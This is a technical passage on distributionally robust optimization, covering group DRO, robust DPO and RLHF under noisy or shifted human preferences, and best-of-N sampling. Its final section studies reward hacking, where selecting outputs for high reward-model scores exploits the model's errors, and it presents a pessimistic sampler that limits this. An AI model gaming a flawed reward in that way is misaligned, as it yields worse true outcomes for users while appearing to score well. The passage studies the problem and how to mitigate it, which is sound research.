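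100 + 2*x*² + 0.1 × (40 − 20*x*),

which is lowest at half an hour. The typical mean rises from 100 to 100.5, so the premium is 0.5. The worst-case mean falls from 104 to 103.5, so the net gain in the worst case is also 0.5.

The two figures are equal because, near any smooth, unique optimum, the typical mean is roughly μ₀ + *hx*²/2 and the standard deviation is roughly σ − *gx*. The robust choice is *x* = √ρ × *g*/*h*. It raises the typical mean by ρ*g*²/(2*h*) and lowers the worst-case addition by ρ*g*²/*h*. The net worst-case gain is therefore ρ*g*²/(2*h*), the same as the premium. Both are proportional to ρ, while the danger, √ρ × σ, is proportional to √ρ. When ρ is small, the hedge raises the typical mean only slightly, but it also removes only a small part of the danger. If the future will be either the typical case or the worst one, the hedge helps on average only if the worst case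 has more than a 50% chance.

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) reports a result that sounds more encouraging. It replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on distance from the data, and a parameter δ, which roughly corresponds to √ρ, sets the amount of robustness. For small δ, robustness lowers average performance by an amount of order δ² and variance by an amount of order δ.

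The results are consistent if we separate the size of the danger from the size of the hedge. In the review example, the developer could choose the amount of review as if ρ were 0.0001 while the danger stays at ρ = 0.01. This adds three minutes of review instead of thirty. The premium is only 0.005, and the worst-case mean falls by 0.095. The break-even chance drops from 50% to 5%, although the developer gets only about a fifth of the gain that thirty minutes would give.

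When many designs perform equally well in the typical case, choosing the robust one doesn't worsen typical performance. Suppose two designs both have a mean loss of 100, but their standard deviations are 40 and 20. Choosing the second keeps the mean loss at 100 and lowers the worst-case mean from 104 to 102. This gain is proportional to √ρ instead of ρ, and √ρ is much larger than ρ when the radius is small.

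### Named groups and neural networks

Large neural networks seem a good place to look for such ties, since many different networks can fit the same training data perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested DRO with named groups on three tasks. The Waterbirds task used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The CelebA task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The MultiNLI task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

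Ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. Switching to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% without lowering average accuracy, but it barely helped on the other two tasks.

It failed there because the networks already fitted nearly every training case in every group. The worst group's training loss was close to zero, so minimizing it gave almost the same result as minimizing the average. Networks with nearly equal training loss could still differ in how well they did on new cases from the small groups.

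Sagawa and colleagues then added strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They used either a large penalty on the network's weights or early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. A network restricted this way can't fit every group at once, and the training objective determines which group it fits less well.

| Task and restriction | Ordinary training, average / worst group | Restricted group DRO, average / worst group | Premium | Protection |
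|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weight penalty | 97.3% / 60.0% | 96.6% / 84.6% | 0.7 points | 24.6 points |
| CelebA, weight penalty | 94.8% / 41.1% | 93.5% / 86.7% | 1.3 points | 45.6 points |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.5% / 65.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% | 1.1 points | 12.0 points |

If the alternative to the typical case is that every future case comes from the model's worst group, the break-even chance is about 3% for the image tasks and 8% for the language task. This trade-off is far better than in the smooth example because the designer knows which shift to expect.

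Adding the weight penalty to the ordinary objective, without DRO, lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 21.3%, because the restricted network fit the common groups at the expense of the rare one. The type of regularization also matters, since a larger weight penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

Even with strong regularization, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding *C*/√*n* to each group's training loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a tunable constant, so that training focuses more on small groups. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) confirms that regularization matters on CelebA, where the worst group's gap grew with a smaller weight penalty, longer training and less of the random noise added to protect privacy. Accuracy on the worst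 group also fluctuated widely during training, so a developer needs separate validation data to decide when to stop.

These are small models by current standards, and the method requires a group label for every training example. Researchers have also applied DRO to training language models on human preferences.

### The price of robustness

In some problems, the uncertain quantities are numbers in a constraint, such as the weights of goods in a ship's hold. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) assume that each of these numbers lies within a known range around its listed value. The most cautious plan leaves enough room for every number to take its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead choose a count Γ and leave enough room for any Γ of the uncertain numbers to do so.

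The plan is certain to work if no more than Γ numbers differ from their listed values. If more of them do, it still works with high probability, provided that the errors are independent and symmetric around the listed values. With *n* uncertain numbers, the chance of violating the constraint is then at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)), and a sharper bound is approximately

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√*n*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds whatever the exact distributions of the errors are, so it is also a guarantee over an ambiguity set.

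They tested the method on a knapsack problem, which meant choosing the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each item had a listed weight between 20 and 29, which could be wrong by up to 10%. With no protection, the best load was worth 5,592, but a load whose listed weights add up to the limit would be too heavy about half the time. With Γ = 36.8, the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%, and the value fell by 1.54% to 5,506. Full protection reduced the value by 5.5% to 5,283.

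Partial protection sacrifices little performance here because independent errors mostly cancel. With *n* uncertain values, the worst possible total error grows in proportion to *n*, but the largest plausible total error grows only in proportion to √*n*. To keep the chance of violation below 1%, a planner has to protect against about 34 bad values out of 200, or 105 out of 2,000. With only five uncertain values, the bound requires protection against all five.

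In PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables, switching from full to partial protection helped much less. Bertsimas and Sim assumed that coefficients with suspiciously many decimal places could be wrong by up to 2%. Full protection made the best result 7.11% worse. Accepting a violation bound of 2.28% reduced this loss only to 6.90%, and even a bound of 50% left a loss of 3.68%. No constraint contained more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and 21 of the 93 affected constraints contained just one, so errors had little opportunity to cancel out.

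Independence matters as much as the number of errors. In the knapsack with Γ = 36.8, the plan leaves at most 36.8 × 2.9 ≈ 107 units of spare capacity. If a faulty scale makes every item 3% heavier than listed, a fully packed load will exceed the limit, even though each error is well within its 10% range. For errors with a few shared causes, Bertsimas and Sim offer a variant in which the number of causes replaces *n*. With only five causes, the planner must again protect against all of them. A developer therefore needs evidence that the errors have many separate causes before relying on partial protection.

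### Choosing the radius

One approach is to make the set just large enough to cover sampling error. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) sets the size of a divergence set from a chi-squared quantile with one degree of freedom, which is 3.84 at 95% confidence. In the variance formula, this gives ρ = 3.84/*n* for *n* observed cases. With 384 cases, ρ is 0.01. The 13% in the monitor example is therefore the upper end of the usual 95% interval around a measured rate of 10%, and it does not account for future cases differing from the observed ones.

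Real shifts can be much larger. If one kind of request doubles from 10% to 20% of traffic, the chi-squared distance is about 0.11, eleven times the radius in the example. A set of that size allows the failure rate to double from 10% to 20%. A developer can't tell from a single period's data how large such changes will be, but can measure how much the mix of cases has changed between past months or between customers. The developer then makes the weak assumption that future shifts will be no larger than a chosen multiple of past ones.

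Requiring the set to contain the true distribution with high confidence often makes it far too large. In one test by Gotoh and colleagues, an investor divided money among ten industry portfolios using 50 months of returns. The standard confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to values of δ from 55 to 63, but a value between 2 and 5 gave a reasonable trade-off between variance and expected utility. At δ = 3, the estimated variance fell by 42% and the expected utility by only 0.07%.

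Gotoh and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, to estimate the average and variance for many values of δ, and then choosing a point on the resulting curve. In this example, choosing by the average alone would have led to no hedging. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also recommend resampling for Wasserstein sets, because the theoretical radius is too conservative and shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With ten-dimensional data, halving it requires about 1,000 times as many cases. But resampled data come from the same distribution as the original data, so this procedure finds a radius that guards against overfitting but provides little information about future shifts.

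Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, put a limit on the premium for a standard engineering problem. A controller has to keep a system near its target with little effort while random disturbances push it away, and both deviations and effort cost their squares. Martin and Belgioioso compare a controller designed for a Wasserstein set with an ideal one designed with full knowledge of the true distribution of disturbances. If the set contains the true distribution, the robust controller's relative excess cost is at most

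2*a*²*r*(2*b* + *r*),

where *r* is the radius, *b* is the largest standard deviation of the observed disturbances in any direction and *a* is one divided by the smallest true one. For disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the limit is about 4% at *r* = 0.01 and 42% at *r* = 0.1. It grows linearly while *r* is small and quadratically later. Since this is an upper limit, it is compatible with the smaller premium that the smooth argument predicts at very small radii.

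In the simulations, a little robustness lowered the true cost when only 50 or 100 disturbances had been observed, because it reduced overfitting. With more data, any increase in the radius raised the true cost. The guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. The simulated problem had 14 random quantities, so halving the permitted excess cost multiplies the required number of observations by about 16,000. However, the limit held in simulations with far fewer observations than the theorem requires.

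### Is DRO too pessimistic?

Critics often complain that robust methods prepare for distributions that will never occur, and a portfolio experiment by Bertsimas and Sim shows the harm this can do. It used 150 stocks with independent returns, and those with higher expected returns were riskier. With no protection, the best plan was to put everything into the stock with the highest expected return. At Γ = 15, the plan spread the money over many stocks. The expected return fell from 20% to 17.2%, but the worst result in 10,000 simulations improved from a loss of 8.9% to a gain of 12.1%. At Γ = 45, the plan again put everything into one stock, the one with the best worst-case return. The expected return fell to 15.0%, and the standard deviation of the return was nearly twice as high as at Γ = 40. Diversification doesn't help if every stock does as badly as possible at once, so an investor who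 plans for that case doesn't diversify, even though it would help in all other cases.

DRO avoids this extreme by limiting the adversary to a set of distributions, but a badly chosen set can have a similar effect. Sagawa and colleagues used named groups partly because large divergence sets can lead to models optimized for implausible distributions. In many problems, the robust design is also the best design for one distribution in the set, called the least favourable distribution. If the designer computes this distribution and finds it implausible, the set is too large or has the wrong shape.

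A divergence set can have the wrong shape for a problem, and shrinking its radius won't fix that. In such a set, the adversary gives the most extra weight to the cases with the highest losses, whatever the reason for those losses. With ρ = 0.01, a case whose loss is ten standard deviations above the mean counts double. This is the intended protection if the loss is high because the case is rare and difficult, but if someone entered the wrong label, DRO gives the error more influence, whereas a robust estimate would have given it less. Kuhn and colleagues note that many robust estimators arise from optimizing for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

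A developer who faces both bad labels and distribution shift therefore can't apply both hedges to the same high-loss cases, because the hedge against bad labels lowers their weight and the hedge against shift raises it. The developer first has to check a sample of those cases to find out whether they are mostly mislabeled or mostly just hard. Group DRO has the same weakness with whole groups. If most labels in a small group are wrong, that group will keep the highest loss, and training will concentrate on fitting its errors.

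## Training on human preferences that are noisy or unrepresentative

Developers teach language models what people want partly by asking people to compare answers. A model writes two answers to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer collects thousands of such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to these choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

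σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*))

and *r* is the reward model's score. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The standard algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the margin

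*m* = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the rater chose A, the loss is ℓ(*m*) = log(1 + e^(−*m*)), which shrinks as the model comes to favour A.

Both methods make the strong assumptions that the labels are right and that the raters and prompts resemble the users and prompts the model will have in deployment.

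### Correcting for flipped labels

Suppose raters really prefer A in 80% of comparisons, but a random 10% of the labels point to the wrong answer. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and ordinary training fits the 74%. If the developer knows the flip rate ε, a corrected loss removes this bias:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(*m*) − εℓ(−*m*)] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed Robust DPO in 2024. It corrects the training loss for randomly flipped preference labels so that, averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the right labels. The method relies on the weak assumption that flips are random and occur at a known rate below 50%.

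If A wins a share *P* of the recorded comparisons, the corrected loss trains the model towards a preference for A of (*P* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table gives this target for different guesses of ε. The correct target is 80% in both columns.

| Assumed flip rate | Target if 10% of labels are wrong | Target if all labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
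| 30% | 110% | 125% |

If a developer underestimates the flip rate, the model will be underconfident but will still rank A above B. Overestimating it makes the model overconfident, and once the target reaches 100%, the loss has no minimum and training increases the margin for as long as it runs. A developer who is unsure of the flip rate should therefore guess low.

Large networks can memorize individual pairs, which complicates the correction. For a single pair, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(*m*) − ε*m*/(1 − 2ε), which keeps falling at a steady rate as the margin *m* grows, whereas the ordinary loss ℓ(*m*) flattens out. A network that memorizes a wrong label will therefore become more confident in it than it would under the ordinary loss. The correction also multiplies the variance that labels add to each training step by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.56 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

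*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Robust DPO with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, without adding wrong labels. GPT-4o judged Robust DPO's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 77.8% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 74.8% for ordinary DPO. On Llama 8B, the rates were 74.2% and 72.9%. The reported uncertainties were one to two points, so the test shows no loss in performance from Robust DPO and perhaps a small gain. But HH-RLHF already contains an unknown amount of label noise, so the test doesn't show how Robust DPO performs on clean labels or at a known noise level.

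Many rating errors are systematic rather than random flips. If raters consistently favour long or confident answers, no value of ε corrects the resulting bias.

### Separating hard pairs from bad ones

Robust optimization, as noted earlier, can't tell hard cases from mislabeled ones. Zhu and colleagues try to separate them with classifiers that estimate how closely each answer resembles trusted, human-preferred ones. Their method, DoRA, multiplies each loss by a factor *h* based on these estimates and then minimizes

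λ log(average of exp(*h*ℓ/λ)),

the KL-robust loss with λ held fixed. A pair with a high loss and a low *h* gets little extra weight.

Separate tests of the parts on Mistral 7B used human comparisons plus two machine-written answers per prompt. With RRHF, a method that learns from ranked lists of answers, the KL-robust loss alone lowered the win rate on summaries from 70.0% to 52.8%, and adding the classifiers raised it to 72.0%. With LIRE, another such method, the robust loss alone lowered the win rate from 82.5% to 70.0%, and adding the classifiers raised it to 81.0%. With a version of DPO for ranked lists, the robust loss alone raised the win rate slightly, from 53.3% to 54.0%.

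DoRA assumes that the developer knows which answers to trust, rather than that all the data are good. Its classifiers learned from the dataset's own labels, treating chosen answers as trusted and rejected ones as untrusted, so a consistent bias among the raters would mislead them too.

### Robust versions of RLHF and DPO

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a total variation ambiguity set, which lets an adversary move up to a share ρ of the probability from some cases to others. Ordinary training averages the gradient over a small batch of pairs. Their version takes a weighted average, using the allowed weights that make the batch's loss highest. These weights take ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses and give it all to the pair with the highest. In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.2, that pair's weight rises from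 6% to 26%, and the three pairs with the lowest losses get no weight. At ρ = 1, the model learns from only one pair per batch, which may well be mislabeled. For RLHF, Mandal and colleagues apply this reweighting both when fitting the reward model and during PPO.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two robust forms of DPO. The KL form weights each pair in proportion to exp((ℓ − average ℓ)/τ), where ℓ is the pair's loss and a smaller τ emphasizes high losses more. The Wasserstein form adds a penalty for how steeply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so they measure the slope with respect to the numbers the network uses to represent the words. In practice, this penalty protects against small changes in the text, but not against raters who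 would choose the other answer.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds on the REBEL algorithm, which replaces PPO with a series of regressions. In each round, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, and training adjusts the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, adds a slope penalty for Wasserstein sets, weights for KL sets, or an optimization over a single number for chi-squared sets. It still needs a reward for every answer, and it still assumes those rewards are accurate.

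*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reweights parts of answers instead of whole ones. Its method, DRTO, builds on RTO, a variant of PPO that gives a reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). DRTO cuts each answer into at most eight spans at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, since these often mark a new step in the reasoning. The chi-squared form then applies the variance formula from the previous section to the span losses, and the KL form gives exponentially more weight to high-loss spans.

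### What the theorems promise

For a linear reward model, Mandal and colleagues prove that training for about 1/*t*² steps, with about 1/*t*² pairs per batch, brings the worst-case loss to within order *t* of its minimum. Halving *t* therefore takes about 16 times as many pairs in total. Their result for robust DPO is similar. For the reinforcement learning stage, they analyse natural policy gradient, but their experiments use PPO.

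Xu and colleagues study how quickly the trained parameters approach the best robust ones as the number of pairs *n* grows. They assume a log-linear model and data that cover all the relevant differences between answers, under every distribution in the set. Their bound on the error shrinks as *n*^(−1/4), compared with *n*^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The slower rate came from the method of proof. Sahu and Wells prove a bound of order *d*/*n* on the squared error, where *d* is the number of parameters, which restores the *n*^(−1/2) rate for DRO-REBEL and for the two methods of Xu and colleagues.

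These results concern how fast training approaches the best robust model. They don't cover how much worse that model is than the best ordinary one when the raters and prompts do match, so that gap has to be measured in experiments.

### Scores with and without shift

Mandal and colleagues trained on up to 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a merged collection of preference data. They measured how accurately the preferred answer was picked on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two other datasets, HHH (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (conversations with several turns). For the case without shift, Jin and colleagues trained and tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For the shifted cases, they trained on OpenMathInstruct, a broader set of mathematics problems, and tested on competition problems (MATH-500) and a Spanish translation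 of GSM8K. Each pair of scores in the table lists the ordinary method first and the robust one second.

| Method and model | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Gemma 2B, ρ = 0.2 | 76.5 → 76.4 | HHH 83.3 → 82.4; MT-Bench 72.7 → 72.9 |
| PPO, Gemma 2B, ρ = 0.1 | 59.8 → 59.8 | HHH 66.9 → 68.1; MT-Bench 59.9 → 61.6 |
| DPO, Gemma 2B, ρ = 0.8 | 60.9 → 64.4 | HHH 69.2 → 70.6; MT-Bench 61.1 → 63.5 |
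| DPO, Mistral 7B, ρ = 0.4 | 69.5 → 71.5 | HHH 75.5 → 80.6; MT-Bench 67.7 → 72.1 |
| DRTO, chi-squared, Llama 3 8B | 80.2 → 79.8 | MATH-500 18.0 → 22.4; Spanish 66.0 → 66.8 |
| DRTO, KL, Llama 3 8B | 80.2 → 80.1 | MATH-500 18.0 → 18.8; Spanish 66.0 → 67.6 |

The robust method scores at most 0.4 points below the ordinary one in the typical case, and for DPO it scores higher. This suggests that the ordinary method could have done better. Ordinary DPO made only one pass through the data, and giving more weight to poorly fitted pairs may simply have sped up learning, in which case a longer ordinary run might have gained as much.

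The reward models did worse on RewardBench, a broader benchmark. On Gemma, average accuracy over five runs rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, mostly because of reasoning questions, but fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4. A single run at ρ = 0.4 scored 74.6%, so one run can be badly misleading. On Mistral, the robust reward model was worse than the ordinary one at every radius.

If the results are taken at face value, the chi-squared form of DRTO gives up 0.4 points to gain 4.4 on MATH-500, so using it would be worthwhile if the chance of such a shift is above about 8%. But its gains don't grow with the size of the shift. When the training data were OpenMathInstruct, the largest gain was 5.5 points on the ordinary GSM8K problems, which Jin and colleagues consider closest to the training data, and the smallest was on the Spanish version. The robust runs also used half the penalty for diverging from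 the reference model and generated twice as many answers per round. Some of the improvement may come from those settings, and every figure is from a single training run.

Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to write code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the score rose from 37.8% with RTO to 40.0% with the chi-squared form and 40.5% with the KL form. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example solutions, also reached 40.5%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the score with the KL form fell from 87.8% to 85.4%.

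Xu and colleagues imposed a shift in preferences directly by training GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated choices that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then testing it on mixtures that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO scored best near the training mixture, but its score fell sharply as the mixture changed, while the robust versions stayed stable. They also trained Llama models on choices from an automated reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. On the 8B model, the KL form with τ = 0.01 raised instruction-following from 0.62 to 0.75 and mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks measure ability more than agreement with a new group of raters. The gain in mathematics could also mean that the KL form did less damage to skills the model already had.

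Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperformed both ordinary and robust baselines on the emotion task, on several automated reward objectives and on HH-RLHF.

Most of these methods add a modest amount of computation. DRTO took 16–17% longer than RTO, about 11 hours 40 minutes instead of 10 hours. The KL form of DPO mainly needs the processors to share their losses so that each can compute the average. The Wasserstein form needs a second gradient calculation at every step, and Xu and colleagues left it out of their 8B experiments because they lacked the computing power. Mandal and colleagues solve a small optimization problem for every batch but don't report how long ordinary training takes for comparison.

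### Did the radius fit the test?

Mandal and colleagues tried six radii and used the test benchmarks to identify the best ones. Even if robustness had no effect, the best of six noisy scores would be about 1.3 standard deviations above average, which could account for much of the PPO gain.

Their results allow a fairer test of DPO, in which the radius is chosen on one benchmark and scored on the other. On Gemma, the best radius for HHH gains 2.4 points on MT-Bench, but the best radius for MT-Bench loses 0.7 points on HHH. On Mistral, the gain is 4.4 points and the loss is 4.7. Radii of 0.6 and 0.8 improved DPO on both benchmarks with both models, so the benefit is probably real. But radii this large ruined the reward models' scores on RewardBench, so a developer can't assume that a radius that works for one method will work for another. Jin and colleagues used the same radii for mathematics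 and code, which is better evidence that their setting transfers.

The shifts were also milder than they appear, because Unified-Feedback includes HH-RLHF, which resembles HHH, and Chatbot Arena conversations, which resemble MT-Bench. When Mandal and colleagues removed HH-RLHF from the training data, the robust reward model with ρ = 0.2 gained 2.4 points on HHH. When they instead removed the Chatbot Arena conversations, it lost 0.7 points on MT-Bench.

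A more realistic test would use the choices of people in one country or year for training and those of another for testing. It might also expose the limit noted earlier, that reweighting can only amplify what is already in the data. If a group cast 2% of the votes, a chi-squared set of radius 0.1 lets its share grow to about 6.4%, and a total variation set of radius 0.2 lets it grow to 22%. If the model's users all come from that group, neither set contains the real distribution.

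### Whose preferences should count

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, group DRO can protect the worst-off group of raters. Xu and colleagues describe a version for DPO called Group Robust Preference Optimization.

Suppose 90% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer A nine times out of ten, and the other 10% belong to a group that prefers B just as strongly. Ordinary training leads to an 82% preference for A. Worst-group training leads to 50%, even if the second group is only one rater in a thousand. An even split may be right when the question is how to describe a minority's religion, but not when the minority wants the model to help with fraud, and worst-group training produces it in both cases.

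The loss is also a poor measure of how badly the model serves each group. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on a question, its average loss can't fall below 0.67, however good the model is. If they split 90 to 10, the loss could be as low as 0.33, and would reach 0.67 only if the model predicted their choices barely better than a coin toss. Worst-group training would therefore favour the more divided group, even if the other had far more to gain. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each group from its actual loss fixes this, but the developer has to estimate that minimum from noisy labels.

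The developer still has to decide which groups to specify, which of their preferences are legitimate, and whether a compromise that suits nobody is better than an answer that suits most people. Robust optimization is a way to implement these decisions, but the developer has to justify them on other grounds. When different groups don't need the same answer, the developer can sometimes avoid the compromise by letting the model adapt to the user.

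## Optimizing against an imperfect reward model

Even a carefully trained reward model makes mistakes, and selecting outputs for high scores also selects for those mistakes. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest example, a reference model generates N answers to a prompt and the developer returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Increasing N improves the answers at first, but past some point they get worse even as the top score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking.

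Best-of-N with a large N relies on the strong assumption that the reward model is accurate on any answer that might be selected, including answers that the reference model almost never writes. The weak assumption is that the reward model's average squared error is small on the reference model's answers. This is much easier to check, because the developer can ask people to grade a random sample of them.

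### What a small average error can hide

Let *r*(*y*) be the true quality of an answer *y* and *r̂*(*y*) its score, both between 0 and 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's error by

ε² = average of (*r̂*(*y*) − *r*(*y*))² over the reference model's answers.

A reward model that is exactly right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 and completely wrong about the other one has an ε of only 0.01.

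The damage from such errors depends on how unusual the good answers are. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer, and π(*y*) the probability under some better policy that the developer would like to match. The coverage coefficient is

*C* = average of π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) over the better policy's answers.

Suppose a tenth of the reference model's answers are correct, and the better policy gives only those answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer is then 10 times as likely under the better policy as under the reference model, so *C* is 10.

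Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among sampled answers can guarantee a loss, relative to the better policy, below the order of √(*C*ε²). Their constant is 1/4, for *C* of at least 16. Leaving constants aside, this bound is about 0.03 for *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01. The reward model's errors might all fall on the tenth of answers that matter. An error of 0.03 on those answers and none on the rest gives an ε of about 0.01, and drawing more answers doesn't reveal the error.

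### Why best-of-N gets worse

For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on its answers to √(*C*ε²), where *C* is now that policy's own coverage coefficient. Best-of-N can't return any answer more than N times as often as the reference model writes it, so its coefficient is at most N and its average error at most √(Nε²). This limit grows with N. The bound of Huang and colleagues adds a term for the risk that none of the N answers is good, which shrinks with N. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is

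*C*/N + √(Nε²).

For *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are:

| N | Missing good answers, *C*/N | Exploiting errors, √(Nε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

To see how the second term arises, suppose the reward model scores one answer in 1,000 too high by 0.32 and the rest correctly, so that ε is again 0.01. The overrated answers score 1 but have a true quality of 0.68, and the best of the others score 0.99. Best-of-10 returns an overrated answer about 1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time and loses about 0.2 in true quality on average.

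The best N in the table is about 100, where the bound is still several times the floor. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases no choice of N closes this gap, because the loss never falls below the order of ε^(2/3). The developer also has to find the right N without knowing *C* or ε for each prompt.

### A pessimistic sampler

Huang and colleagues propose a sampler that maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty. The penalty is half the chi-squared distance from the reference model, which also defines the chi-squared ambiguity sets described earlier. It equals (*C* − 1)/2, where *C* is the sampler's coverage coefficient, so it is largest for policies on which a reward model with a small ε could still be badly wrong.

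The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the weight

*w*(*y*) = max((*r̂*(*y*) − λ)/β, 0).

The sampler approximates it in four steps.

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Draw a second batch and go through it in order, accepting each answer with probability *w*(*y*)/*M*, where *M* = (1 − λ)/β is the weight of a perfect score.
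4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more ordinary answer from the reference model if the whole batch fails.

Suppose the reference model writes five answers equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.24. The cutoff is then 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0, 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5. The sampler accepts the last three answers with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it returns them about 17%, 33% and 50% of the time. If the last answer's score of 1 is wrong, best-of-N with a large N would still return that answer almost every time, while the sampler would return it half the time.

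With enough draws, the loss relative to the better policy is at most of the order of

√(*C*ε²) + β*C* + ε²/β.

The first term is unavoidable loss, the second is the loss from caution, and the third is the loss from exploiting errors in the reward model. For *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003, which makes each term about 0.03. If the reward model is accurate, only β*C* remains, so the loss from caution is at most on the order of 0.03. The sampler needs roughly 300 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 100 for well-tuned best-of-N.

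The sampler's guarantee holds however many answers it draws, unlike that of best-of-N. But the developer has to choose β, and a value ten times too high or too low raises one of the terms to about 0.3.

### Results on school and competition problems

Huang and colleagues tested the sampler on three sets of questions with checkable answers: GSM8K (school arithmetic), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple choice) and MATH (competition problems). The reference model in the table is Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. Best-of-N used 8,192 answers per question. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model, first for best-of-N and then for the pessimistic sampler.

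| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers on GSM8K than no selection, and the sampler prevented this. With Llama-RM, the sampler lost less than one point on every task. The reported uncertainties are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two tasks, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

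A developer working on GSM8K may not know whether the reward model is as good as ArmoRM or as bad as OASST. Compared with best-of-N, the sampler scores 0.7 points lower in the good case and 6.5 points higher in the bad one, so it does better on average if the chance of a bad reward model is above about 10%. This comparison favors the sampler, though, because the sampler used the best β for each case while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N.

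### When tuned best-of-N is good enough

Best-of-N does much better when the largest ratio π(*y*)/π₀(*y*), not just the average, is small. If the largest ratio is 10, about 46 draws reduce the chance of missing good answers to about 1%, and the error term is only 0.07. Questions with right and wrong answers are like this because the best policy writes only correct answers, all with the same ratio. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their sampler gained so little on average.

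The largest ratio can be far above the average when quality varies by degrees. For example, if a policy writes 1% of its answers 1,000 times as often as the reference model does, and the rest about equally often, *C* is 11 but the largest ratio is 1,000. The same calculation then requires about 4,600 draws, with an error term of 0.68.

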